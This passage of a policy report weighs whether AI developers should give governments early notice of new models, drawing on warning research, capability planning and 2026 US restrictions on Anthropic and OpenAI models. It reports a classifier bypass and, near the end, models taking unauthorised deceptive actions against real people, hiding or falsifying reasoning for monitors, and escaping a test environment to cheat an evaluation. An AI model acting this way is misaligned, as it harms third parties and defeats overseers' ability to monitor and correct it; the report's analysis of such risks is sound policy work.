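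Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two business-school professors, extended the idea beyond war in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They use the term for events that surprise people who already had all the information needed to foresee them. Their main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. They attribute such surprises partly to people giving the future too little weight and preferring to do nothing rather than something that might go wrong. They also blame organisations that scatter information among departments, and interest groups that lobby to keep arrangements they profit from.

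A leader can believe a notice and still do nothing. Suppose a protective measure costs $2 million now and would prevent $20 million of harm, which the leader thinks is 20 per cent likely. The measure is worth $4 million on average, twice its cost. But the harm would come after the next election, and few voters credit politicians for preventing disasters. If the leader therefore counts only two-fifths of the benefit, the measure is worth $1.6 million to the leader, less than its cost, and the leader does not take it.

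With the same figures, however, the leader would act if better evidence raised the likelihood from 20 per cent to anything above 25 per cent. A vague letter about a powerful new model probably would not do that, but a demonstration in which the model broke into a hospital's network might. Discounting of this kind means that a notice needs stronger evidence to prompt action, but some notices could still provide it.

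Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, criticises research on warning for concentrating on isolated failures and sorting every case into success or failure. That leaves out warnings that reduced the damage without preventing it. Ikani grades each warning on how accurate and timely it was, how well it was communicated within the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. In the three cases Ikani examines (COVID-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and Russia's annexation of Crimea), results often varied widely across these dimensions.

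A collection of ignored warnings can show why officials ignore them but not how often, so it is weak evidence that governments rarely act on warnings. The record of warnings about AI is a better guide, though it is short.

### What a government would need before the letter arrives

Some sceptics are less concerned with whether leaders would listen to a warning than with whether their governments could act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, is the fullest statement of this position. Mengesha wrote it with four colleagues, so it is not independent support for *The Coordination Gap*. The group thinks governments prepare for AI the wrong way round, by predicting which dangers are most likely and then preparing for those, although experts disagree widely about how AI will develop. For example, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national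 risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

The group proposes that officials start from what a government must be able to do, a method defence planners have long used. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented computers outside the company. Officials don't need to know how likely this is to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown.

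Mengesha's group chose four kinds of emergency: AI that escapes human control, AI that helps someone seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones. They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and what damage it would do.

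Mengesha's group has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far. All but one would usually need preparation in advance. In 62 per cent of the combinations the group rated for loss of control, the scenario required something a government could not improvise. The figure was 57 per cent for seizures of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. The group concludes that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing".

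If that is right, laws that require reports are incomplete. California has required AI companies to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both rely on whoever receives the report to trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. Mengesha's group proposes that governments build that capacity to respond, starting with coordination, which is needed in a wide range of scenarios and costs little. A government would name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check its working relationships with AI companies, their customers, suppliers and allied regulators.

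The group does not say what should follow. In its ratings, few scenarios require containment powers, such as cutting off computing power or shutting down a deployed model, but those powers can decide the outcome. They are also the only thing that scenarios threatening human survival require and other global catastrophes do not.

None of this depends on notice from a developer, so the paper supports the sceptics. Its evidence is thin, though. Team members rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they call the results illustrative. They also assumed a generally competent government, so the percentages do not describe any real country. The four kinds of emergency do not include schools or jobs. The lower figures for biology and cyberattacks also suggest that existing agencies could improvise more of a response in those areas, which would make a few weeks' notice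 more useful to them.

*The Coordination Gap* suggests one reason why governments and companies have not built this capacity. Everyone benefits a little from a society that can absorb shocks, but the few who slow down a product or keep staff on standby bear the cost. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous threshold lies for AI either.

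### Notice with a plan attached

Advocates of notice can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a weak response is a reason to prepare rather than to withhold notice. The Genocide Prevention Task Force, an American panel, faced the same objection about mass killing. It granted that early warning could look like the less severe problem, but it was convinced that better warning would raise the chances of prevention, which it thought was the more useful question. George and Holl, who named the warning–response problem, also treated early warning as necessary for any preventive action to succeed.

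Plans can even make notice more valuable. Suppose a developer gives an agency three months' notice of a launch, and trouble arrives one month after the launch. The agency has four months to respond with notice and one month without it, so notice affects whether it is ready on time only if it needs more than one month and no more than four. An agency that needs a year will be late either way. If a plan and some training cut that year to three months, the agency will be ready on time with notice and late without it. It would no longer need the notice only if preparation cut its response time to a month or less.

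Mengesha's group acknowledges that its capability-planning method shows what a government should hold, but not when to invest in measures it needs only in some circumstances. Notice also helps with that timing, because a developer's test result is an obvious trigger for such spending.

In 1965 Wohlstetter advised governments to prepare a finer range of responses, so that they could meet an ambiguous warning with a modest step. Her advice applies to the leader who will not spend $2 million on a 20 per cent chance of harm. Suppose a $100,000 step, such as listing the systems most at risk, would prevent a tenth of the $20 million harm. At 20 per cent likelihood, and with the leader still counting only two-fifths of the benefit, the step is worth $160,000 to him. He would take it on the same evidence that did not persuade him to spend $2 million.

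Mengesha's earlier paper proposes a way to settle such steps beforehand. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state which events trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it had set aside. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation, and one that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

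A notice that matched a filed trigger would already have an owner and a first step. This would resolve much of the trouble over responsibility and some of the ambiguity. The registry would do less to stop leaders from putting off unwelcome decisions, because a company can lose a bond, but it seems unlikely that a ministry would forfeit one over its minister's hesitation.

The reply is also of limited help in judging the autumn of 2022. For a plan to have been ready for OpenAI's letter, someone in government would have had to expect a sudden rush to chatbots and prepare for it.

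## The view that early notice does harm

Sceptics expect officials to ignore a warning. Other critics fear that officials will act on it badly, or that a company will give it for its own ends. These fears challenge the last premise in the case for notice, that telling an agency does more good than harm. The researchers who made that case in 2024 thought the harm would mainly be leaked secrets. After the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, critics could point to other kinds of harm.

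### How a warning could backfire

When the US government limited the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. He added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." An official who learns of a powerful model before launch could do that. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who sees a "de facto licensing regime" forming behind closed doors.

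In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws in software. David Sacks, an investor who used to be President Trump's AI czar and now co-leads his council of science and technology advisers, objects to the way Anthropic gave the warning. He recalled on a podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". In remarks that Gorge News Center published, Sacks said Amodei "spiked the cortisol level", though he granted that there was "some truth to it".

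His complaint is about alarm, and the worry behind it is that frightened officials make poor policy. It also touches on publicity, because a company can hardly tell a government that its model is dangerously capable without telling investors and customers that it is very capable. Anthropic had a reason to want that impression. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by June the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and that its latest valuation had passed $900 billion.

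That doesn't show that the April warning was a sales pitch, and the market's later reaction suggests it would have been an expensive one. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" for investors once Washington began restricting models. A company that expects restrictions has a reason to play down what its models can do. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 called the top version, Sol, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, but also stressed that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Officials have little way to tell how much of either claim is salesmanship unless they can test the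 model, so the publicity objection is stronger against briefings than against pre-release access.

Early notice can also favor some governments over others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the voluntary scheme in Trump's executive order of June 2026 as an exclusive preview for the US government, ahead of any other "trusted partner". There is less evidence for the older fear that agencies would leak companies' secrets. No agency is known to have done so in the episodes of that summer, and the easiest leak to trace was Altman's own memo to his staff, which reached The Information.

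### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

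The US government had plenty of notice. In the weeks before the launch, its testers, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

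Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order covering all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to block all use, including by Americans. He compared the order with the early 1990s restrictions on exporting encryption software, which Washington treated as a munition until the Clinton administration loosened many of the controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

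The government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what it later learned. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos had sent the administration into a panic.

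Anthropic tested how serious the finding was by giving the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. Stamos now works for an AI security company, so he also has an interest in keeping such models available.

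Sacks gave the administration's side in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. He says officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass and "reluctantly" restricted the models when he proved uncooperative. Amodei had argued in three phone calls that the bypass was not a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails. The two sides seem to have roughly agreed on what Amazon's researchers had done but disagreed about whether it mattered.

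SC Media reported that on 14 June Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Nearly 150 people signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* quotes their warning against taking "the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" while adversaries advance. Stamos told Axios that the order had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. Other security experts warned that developers who feared punishment might now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

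The critics' two claims were slightly in tension. If weaker models could do everything Amazon had flagged, defenders could use those models too, and losing Fable did not hurt them on that task. The harm had to come from losing the models' other abilities, especially those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

A hypothetical example shows when a restriction helps defenders. Suppose defenders need six weeks with a model to find and repair the flaws it can expose, and the restriction lasts three weeks. Attackers start work on the day they get an equally good model. Defenders are exposed from that day until they finish the repairs.

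| Who gets the model | Exposure in weeks |
|---|---|
| Everyone, at launch | 6 |
| Nobody for three weeks; attackers have no substitute | 6 |
| Nobody for three weeks; attackers have a substitute that defenders can't use | 9 |
| Only defenders for three weeks; attackers have no substitute | 3 |

The order of 12 June cut off Glasswing's defenders along with everyone else. By this reckoning, it could not have shortened the exposure, and it would have lengthened it if attackers had an equally capable model. Whether they did is disputed. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, while Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had no equal. The figures do not account for the time a suspension might give to repair the safeguards.

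Anthropic used that time to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted a similar trade-off, writing that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes the original order harder to justify.

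On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 blocked. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his notice, which cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for and address security problems proactively. Access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

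This is good evidence that an alarmed government can act hastily, but much weaker evidence against notice. The order followed a report about a model by a private company's researchers, and officials could have received that report and panicked over it even if Anthropic had never told them anything. The April briefings may have made them quicker to panic, as Sacks's account would suggest, but nobody can know how they would have reacted in June without those briefings. The administration's interest in testing may also predate Mythos. A source for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a framework was in the works before the model's release set off the alarm.

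### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI's next launch is the clearest case of notice leading to a restriction. After the company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release the models first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

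OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, although OpenAI said it fell below the company's own threshold for critical cyber danger. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

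OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected instead to the lack of rules. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said of how the administration was choosing who got the model.

Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff travelled to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz notes that the approved list went beyond the voluntary review in the June executive order.

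Altman's objection has a real basis, because officials could not have limited the launch if OpenAI had said nothing beforehand. It is less clear that silence would have been better for OpenAI or its users. The administration had pulled a comparable model off the market two weeks earlier, and it could well have done the same to GPT-5.6 after an unannounced launch, taking away a tool customers had already started using. If so, the preview replaced a sudden withdrawal with a delay of about two weeks, though this is an inference, since OpenAI did give notice. The staged release could also have given defenders a head start, as in the last line of the table, if the 20 customers included the people who repair important software.

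Officials may have kept a role in choosing customers after that launch. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need government approval. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing in early June. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* covers the report and quotes a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be literally true if companies are choosing to ask for approval because of what happened in June.

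Sacks was also unhappy. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He had blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington and then defended the order against its models, but by late June he was warning against restricting American models at all. His view makes more sense as an objection to slowing American companies than as an objection to informing officials.

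Companies have so far kept giving notice, though they might be expected to stop if it brings restrictions. On 30 June Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. OpenAI later let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both companies were dealing with a government that had just shown it could interfere with a launch, so they may have cooperated more out of caution than because they believed in notice.

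### The request about UK AISI

In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the report, identifies Politico's sources as a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior administration official. Both this account and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* give the official's explanation that the White House wants to secure American systems before American partners see the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

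Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, and it declined to comment on Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time within a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

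Waiting for the American review can leave British testers no time with a model before launch. If a company finishes a model 30 days before launch and the review takes all 30, British testers get it on launch day. A briefing would still let British officials start the work that doesn't need the model, and Politico described the request as being about sharing models.

Britain is worse off than when developers routinely let UK AISI test models before release, but no worse off than if no government received notice. The episode therefore counts against the way Washington wants to share early access, but it gives Britain no reason to prefer that no government have early access.

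A better reason for caution about access, which the official did not raise in the published remarks, is that models can act against real people during testing. In July UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol an internet connection for cybersecurity tests and turned off key safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is building new network controls. Pre-release access lets a government discover such behaviour before the public encounters it, but it also carries a risk that a briefing does not, so each additional government that tests a model needs to be able to contain it.

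### Whether rules would have prevented it

Many critics of the June restrictions wanted the government involved. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that favors both AI and safety rules, told CNN that it is appropriate for a government to recall a dangerous model, but he criticised the "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach". Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe launches through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build with "a moving target".

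Supporters of early notice reply that the harm came from the lack of rules, and that officials can receive early information without deciding who gets the product. In May, some officials in Washington wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

A rule would have been useful in the Fable dispute. Officials had learned much about the safeguards from weeks of testing before the launch, but nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score close to the bottom on the first measure,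 because older models could do the same. An official who had that score on Friday afternoon might have telephoned the company and left the model running over the weekend. However, Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and its own case scores well on it, so other governments and companies would have reason to want a say in the scoring.

On 4 August the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets developers hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish it. Reports described the covered models as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready to launch, which makes the test results more relevant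 but shortens the warning. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework, although several of the Chinese models that worry Washington are open-weight.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models with what looks like government approval. Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews in the open, as her bill would require. But public tests have a drawback, since companies could try to "game" the benchmarks on which a rule depends, as Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios.

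An unpublished framework is a poor test of the reply, since much of the complaint in June was about secrecy. But a clear, published procedure could still let the government approve customers one by one, and Altman and Thierer would object to that however openly officials did it. The request about UK AISI is even harder to reconcile with the reply, because the official who defended the request described it as settled policy. If Washington published that policy, British testers would still have to wait, though they could plan around the delay.

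## What developers knew before each launch that governments did not

Advocates of earlier notice assume that a developer knows something about its model that officials do not, and knows it early enough to give them useful lead time. Companies, former officials and reporters have since disclosed enough to check both assumptions roughly for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had less to reveal about ChatGPT, the model that shocked governments, than about GPT-4, which it had not yet released.

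Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, gives a general reason to expect developers to know more than governments. In Klein's podcast interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he says the US Defense Department paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight, radar, GPS and the internet, so the government understood those technologies and could influence their development. It did not pay for modern AI, so "by default" it has neither advantage. Some information may still get out of the companies. Buchanan also worried that foreign spies might overhear employees discussing valuable techniques at San Francisco house parties, and government officials who attended could presumably hear them too.

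### ChatGPT

Most of what made ChatGPT work was public well before its launch on 30 November 2022. Paying developers could already use GPT-3 and, during 2022, models from its successor series, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also published its method for improving a model with human feedback. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that writes for policy-makers, reported in its December 2022 newsletter that ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and referred readers to its coverage of the feedback method from earlier that year. An official in Washington who read the newsletter could therefore have known the basic method months before the launch.

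The craze had a precedent. CSET compared the flood of ChatGPT screenshots with the one that followed OpenAI's release of DALL-E 2, an image generator, earlier in 2022. Governments were already paying attention to AI. On 5 December American and European officials published a joint study of its effects on their workforces, and three days later the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would require federal agencies to list their uses of AI.

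Some officials had worked with the technology for longer. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency hired a Silicon Valley firm, Rhombus Power, to trace the Chinese trade in fentanyl. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the firm used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had alone, but that result came from the whole system, not just the part that wrote text. The firm was selling its product, and the official who praised it had coordinated the project. The text generators of 2019 were also far weaker than ChatGPT.

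Even if the account of the fentanyl operation is accurate, it shows only that one agency had some experience with generative AI. Nobody outside the agency seems to have heard about that part of the operation until Bajak reported it in 2024, and it is hard to see how a state education department would have learned of it.

Only OpenAI knew that it was about to put a free chatbot online for anyone to use, and it had not known this for long. According to press accounts from early 2023, managers gave staff about two weeks' notice of the release, and the chatbot's popularity astonished the people who had built it. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board at the time, has said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. She helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive a year later and told the story to explain why, so she had a motive to make him look secretive. She also worked at CSET,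 so she was about as well placed as anyone in Washington to hear of an OpenAI product in advance.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI could have given governments about two weeks' notice of ChatGPT. To give more, it would have had to decide earlier or launch later. It could have described the underlying model much sooner, but its customers were already using it.

### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the model far more powerful than anything he had seen, but he kept testing it internally because he feared that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so it could have told governments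 about the model roughly six months before its release.

Amodei told TIME that he suspects he was right to delay releasing Claude, though "it's not totally clear-cut". His concern about starting a race was a weaker reason not to describe Claude to officials, since a confidential briefing would have started one only if it leaked. In TIME's account, ChatGPT alerted regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years. If that is right, an earlier demonstration of Claude might have alerted them sooner, though a small start-up with an unfamiliar name might have struggled to get a meeting.

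OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it on 14 March 2023. Outsiders knew the model was coming, but not what it would be able to do. CSET's December 2022 newsletter mentioned that industry insiders expected it as soon as 2023. The US commerce secretary saw a preview, but most governments seem to have had little beyond the rumours.

GPT-4 offers the best support in this period for advocates of earlier notice. If trouble started a month after launch, two weeks' notice of ChatGPT would have made the difference only for an agency that needed about four to six weeks to respond. Seven months' notice of GPT-4 would have made the difference for any agency that needed more than one month and up to eight, which covers much of what governments do.

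ChatGPT, however, acted as a public warning of GPT-4. By March 2023 officials had had fifteen weeks to use a weaker model from the same company, and Husic's department, the White House and the European Parliament were all working on AI. With private notice of GPT-4 in January, officials would have learned how much better the next model was. They would have learned more from notice in October 2022, but they would not yet have seen ChatGPT and, like the legislators who skipped Jack Clark's tutorials, might not have been very interested.

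### How much OpenAI itself knew about GPT-4

A company can first test a finished model when training ends, but it does not understand the model until later. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements that show how far apart those dates are.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by a quantity called perplexity. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in real text. Let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*. Over a passage of *N* tokens that the model has not seen before, its log-perplexity is

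H = −(1/N) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is e^H. Lower is better. The quantity e^−H is also easy to interpret, because it is the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean of those probabilities).

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 per cent. Receiving those figures in August 2022 would not have helped a minister understand what the new model could do.

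Yet that small improvement came with a large change in what the model could do. GPT-4 could reason productively by writing out intermediate steps, an ability that later led to reasoning models. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear when models reach a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

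Regular testing does not always give early warning either. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when its researchers upgraded one model and it began to answer long-standing questions, one after another. If OpenAI had warned governments a month before that upgrade, it would presumably have described a model that was not very good at open problems.

So OpenAI could have given less useful notice of GPT-4 than the seven months before its launch suggest. In September 2022 it could have described some early test results. By January 2023, two months before launch, it could have described far more. Pistillo and Stix ask for reports of early precursors, which would give governments more time but less information. The same trade-off applies to reports on a finished model.

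A company could still send officials the scores along with its test results, and Pachocki wants developers to go further and agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measurements but points out that they cover only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores because OpenAI improved its models over that period mostly through training after that stage. A government that watched only this number would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025. The scores are also hard to compare between companies because companies split text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of measurement.

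### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is built on V3, which DeepSeek had published the month before, and the company had already made a series of earlier models public. Buchanan told Klein that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since November 2023. He was defending his own record, so he had reason to deny being surprised, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek published its first model that month and anybody could have started watching then.

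R1's reasoning ability was not new either, since OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. Officials in Washington seem to have been surprised that a Chinese company could come close to o1 so soon and apparently so cheaply, and that the public would care. Within about a week, DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, technology shares had fallen sharply, and President Trump had called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Much of the surprise was about uptake. The surprise about cost and Chinese progress concerned a competitor, and officials could have anticipated much of it from V3.

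DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, when Buchanan and the other officials who had followed the company for Biden were leaving their jobs. Klein notes that the incoming team had strong views on AI, so they were not novices, but they could use what their predecessors had learned about DeepSeek only if it was passed on to them.

American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not have given notice of DeepSeek's R1, because they can report only on their own models. Only DeepSeek had the results before it published them, and it had no duty to tell the American government. Biden's order on reporting safety tests did not apply to a Chinese company training its models in China. A future treaty might require Chinese developers to warn the American government, but no such arrangement existed in 2025.

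At most, an American company's report could have served as a rough forecast of Chinese progress. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei said in November 2026 that American developers' lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If something similar held in 2024, officials could have assumed that a Chinese equivalent of o1 would follow before long. They could have drawn that conclusion without confidential notice, since OpenAI had launched o1 in public.

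Reading what Chinese developers publish would have been more useful. CSET was already translating Chinese documents on AI for American readers in 2022, including new regulations from Shenzhen and Shanghai. Translation costs little compared with testing models and covers companies that would never write to the Commerce Department.

### Models that may never launch

This report has so far counted lead time from the launch, but that became harder in late 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many of their employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training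 new ones.

Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and people who worry about a product may talk to reporters more readily than people who don't. But in the replies she quotes, company spokespeople do not dispute that stronger models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model does not become safe just because it stays in-house, and that Anthropic might hold back at its own expense.

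There is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's chart of perplexity scores also includes an internal model a further step ahead of GPT-6.2.

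The first premise of the argument for notice therefore looks stronger here than in any earlier case, since these companies clearly know things about their models that the public does not. But they may know less than they would like. Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a model can mislead its developer during testing, the developer's report to a government will contain the same mistakes.

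Members of Congress reacted to the story as news. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year. The executive branch may have known more, because its testers may have seen some of the models. The voluntary framework of August 2026 would not guarantee testers that access, because it provides for testing in the last weeks before a release, and a model that a company keeps to itself indefinitely would probably never reach that stage.

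An unreleased model can still cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Mills counts this among the incidents that unreleased models caused.

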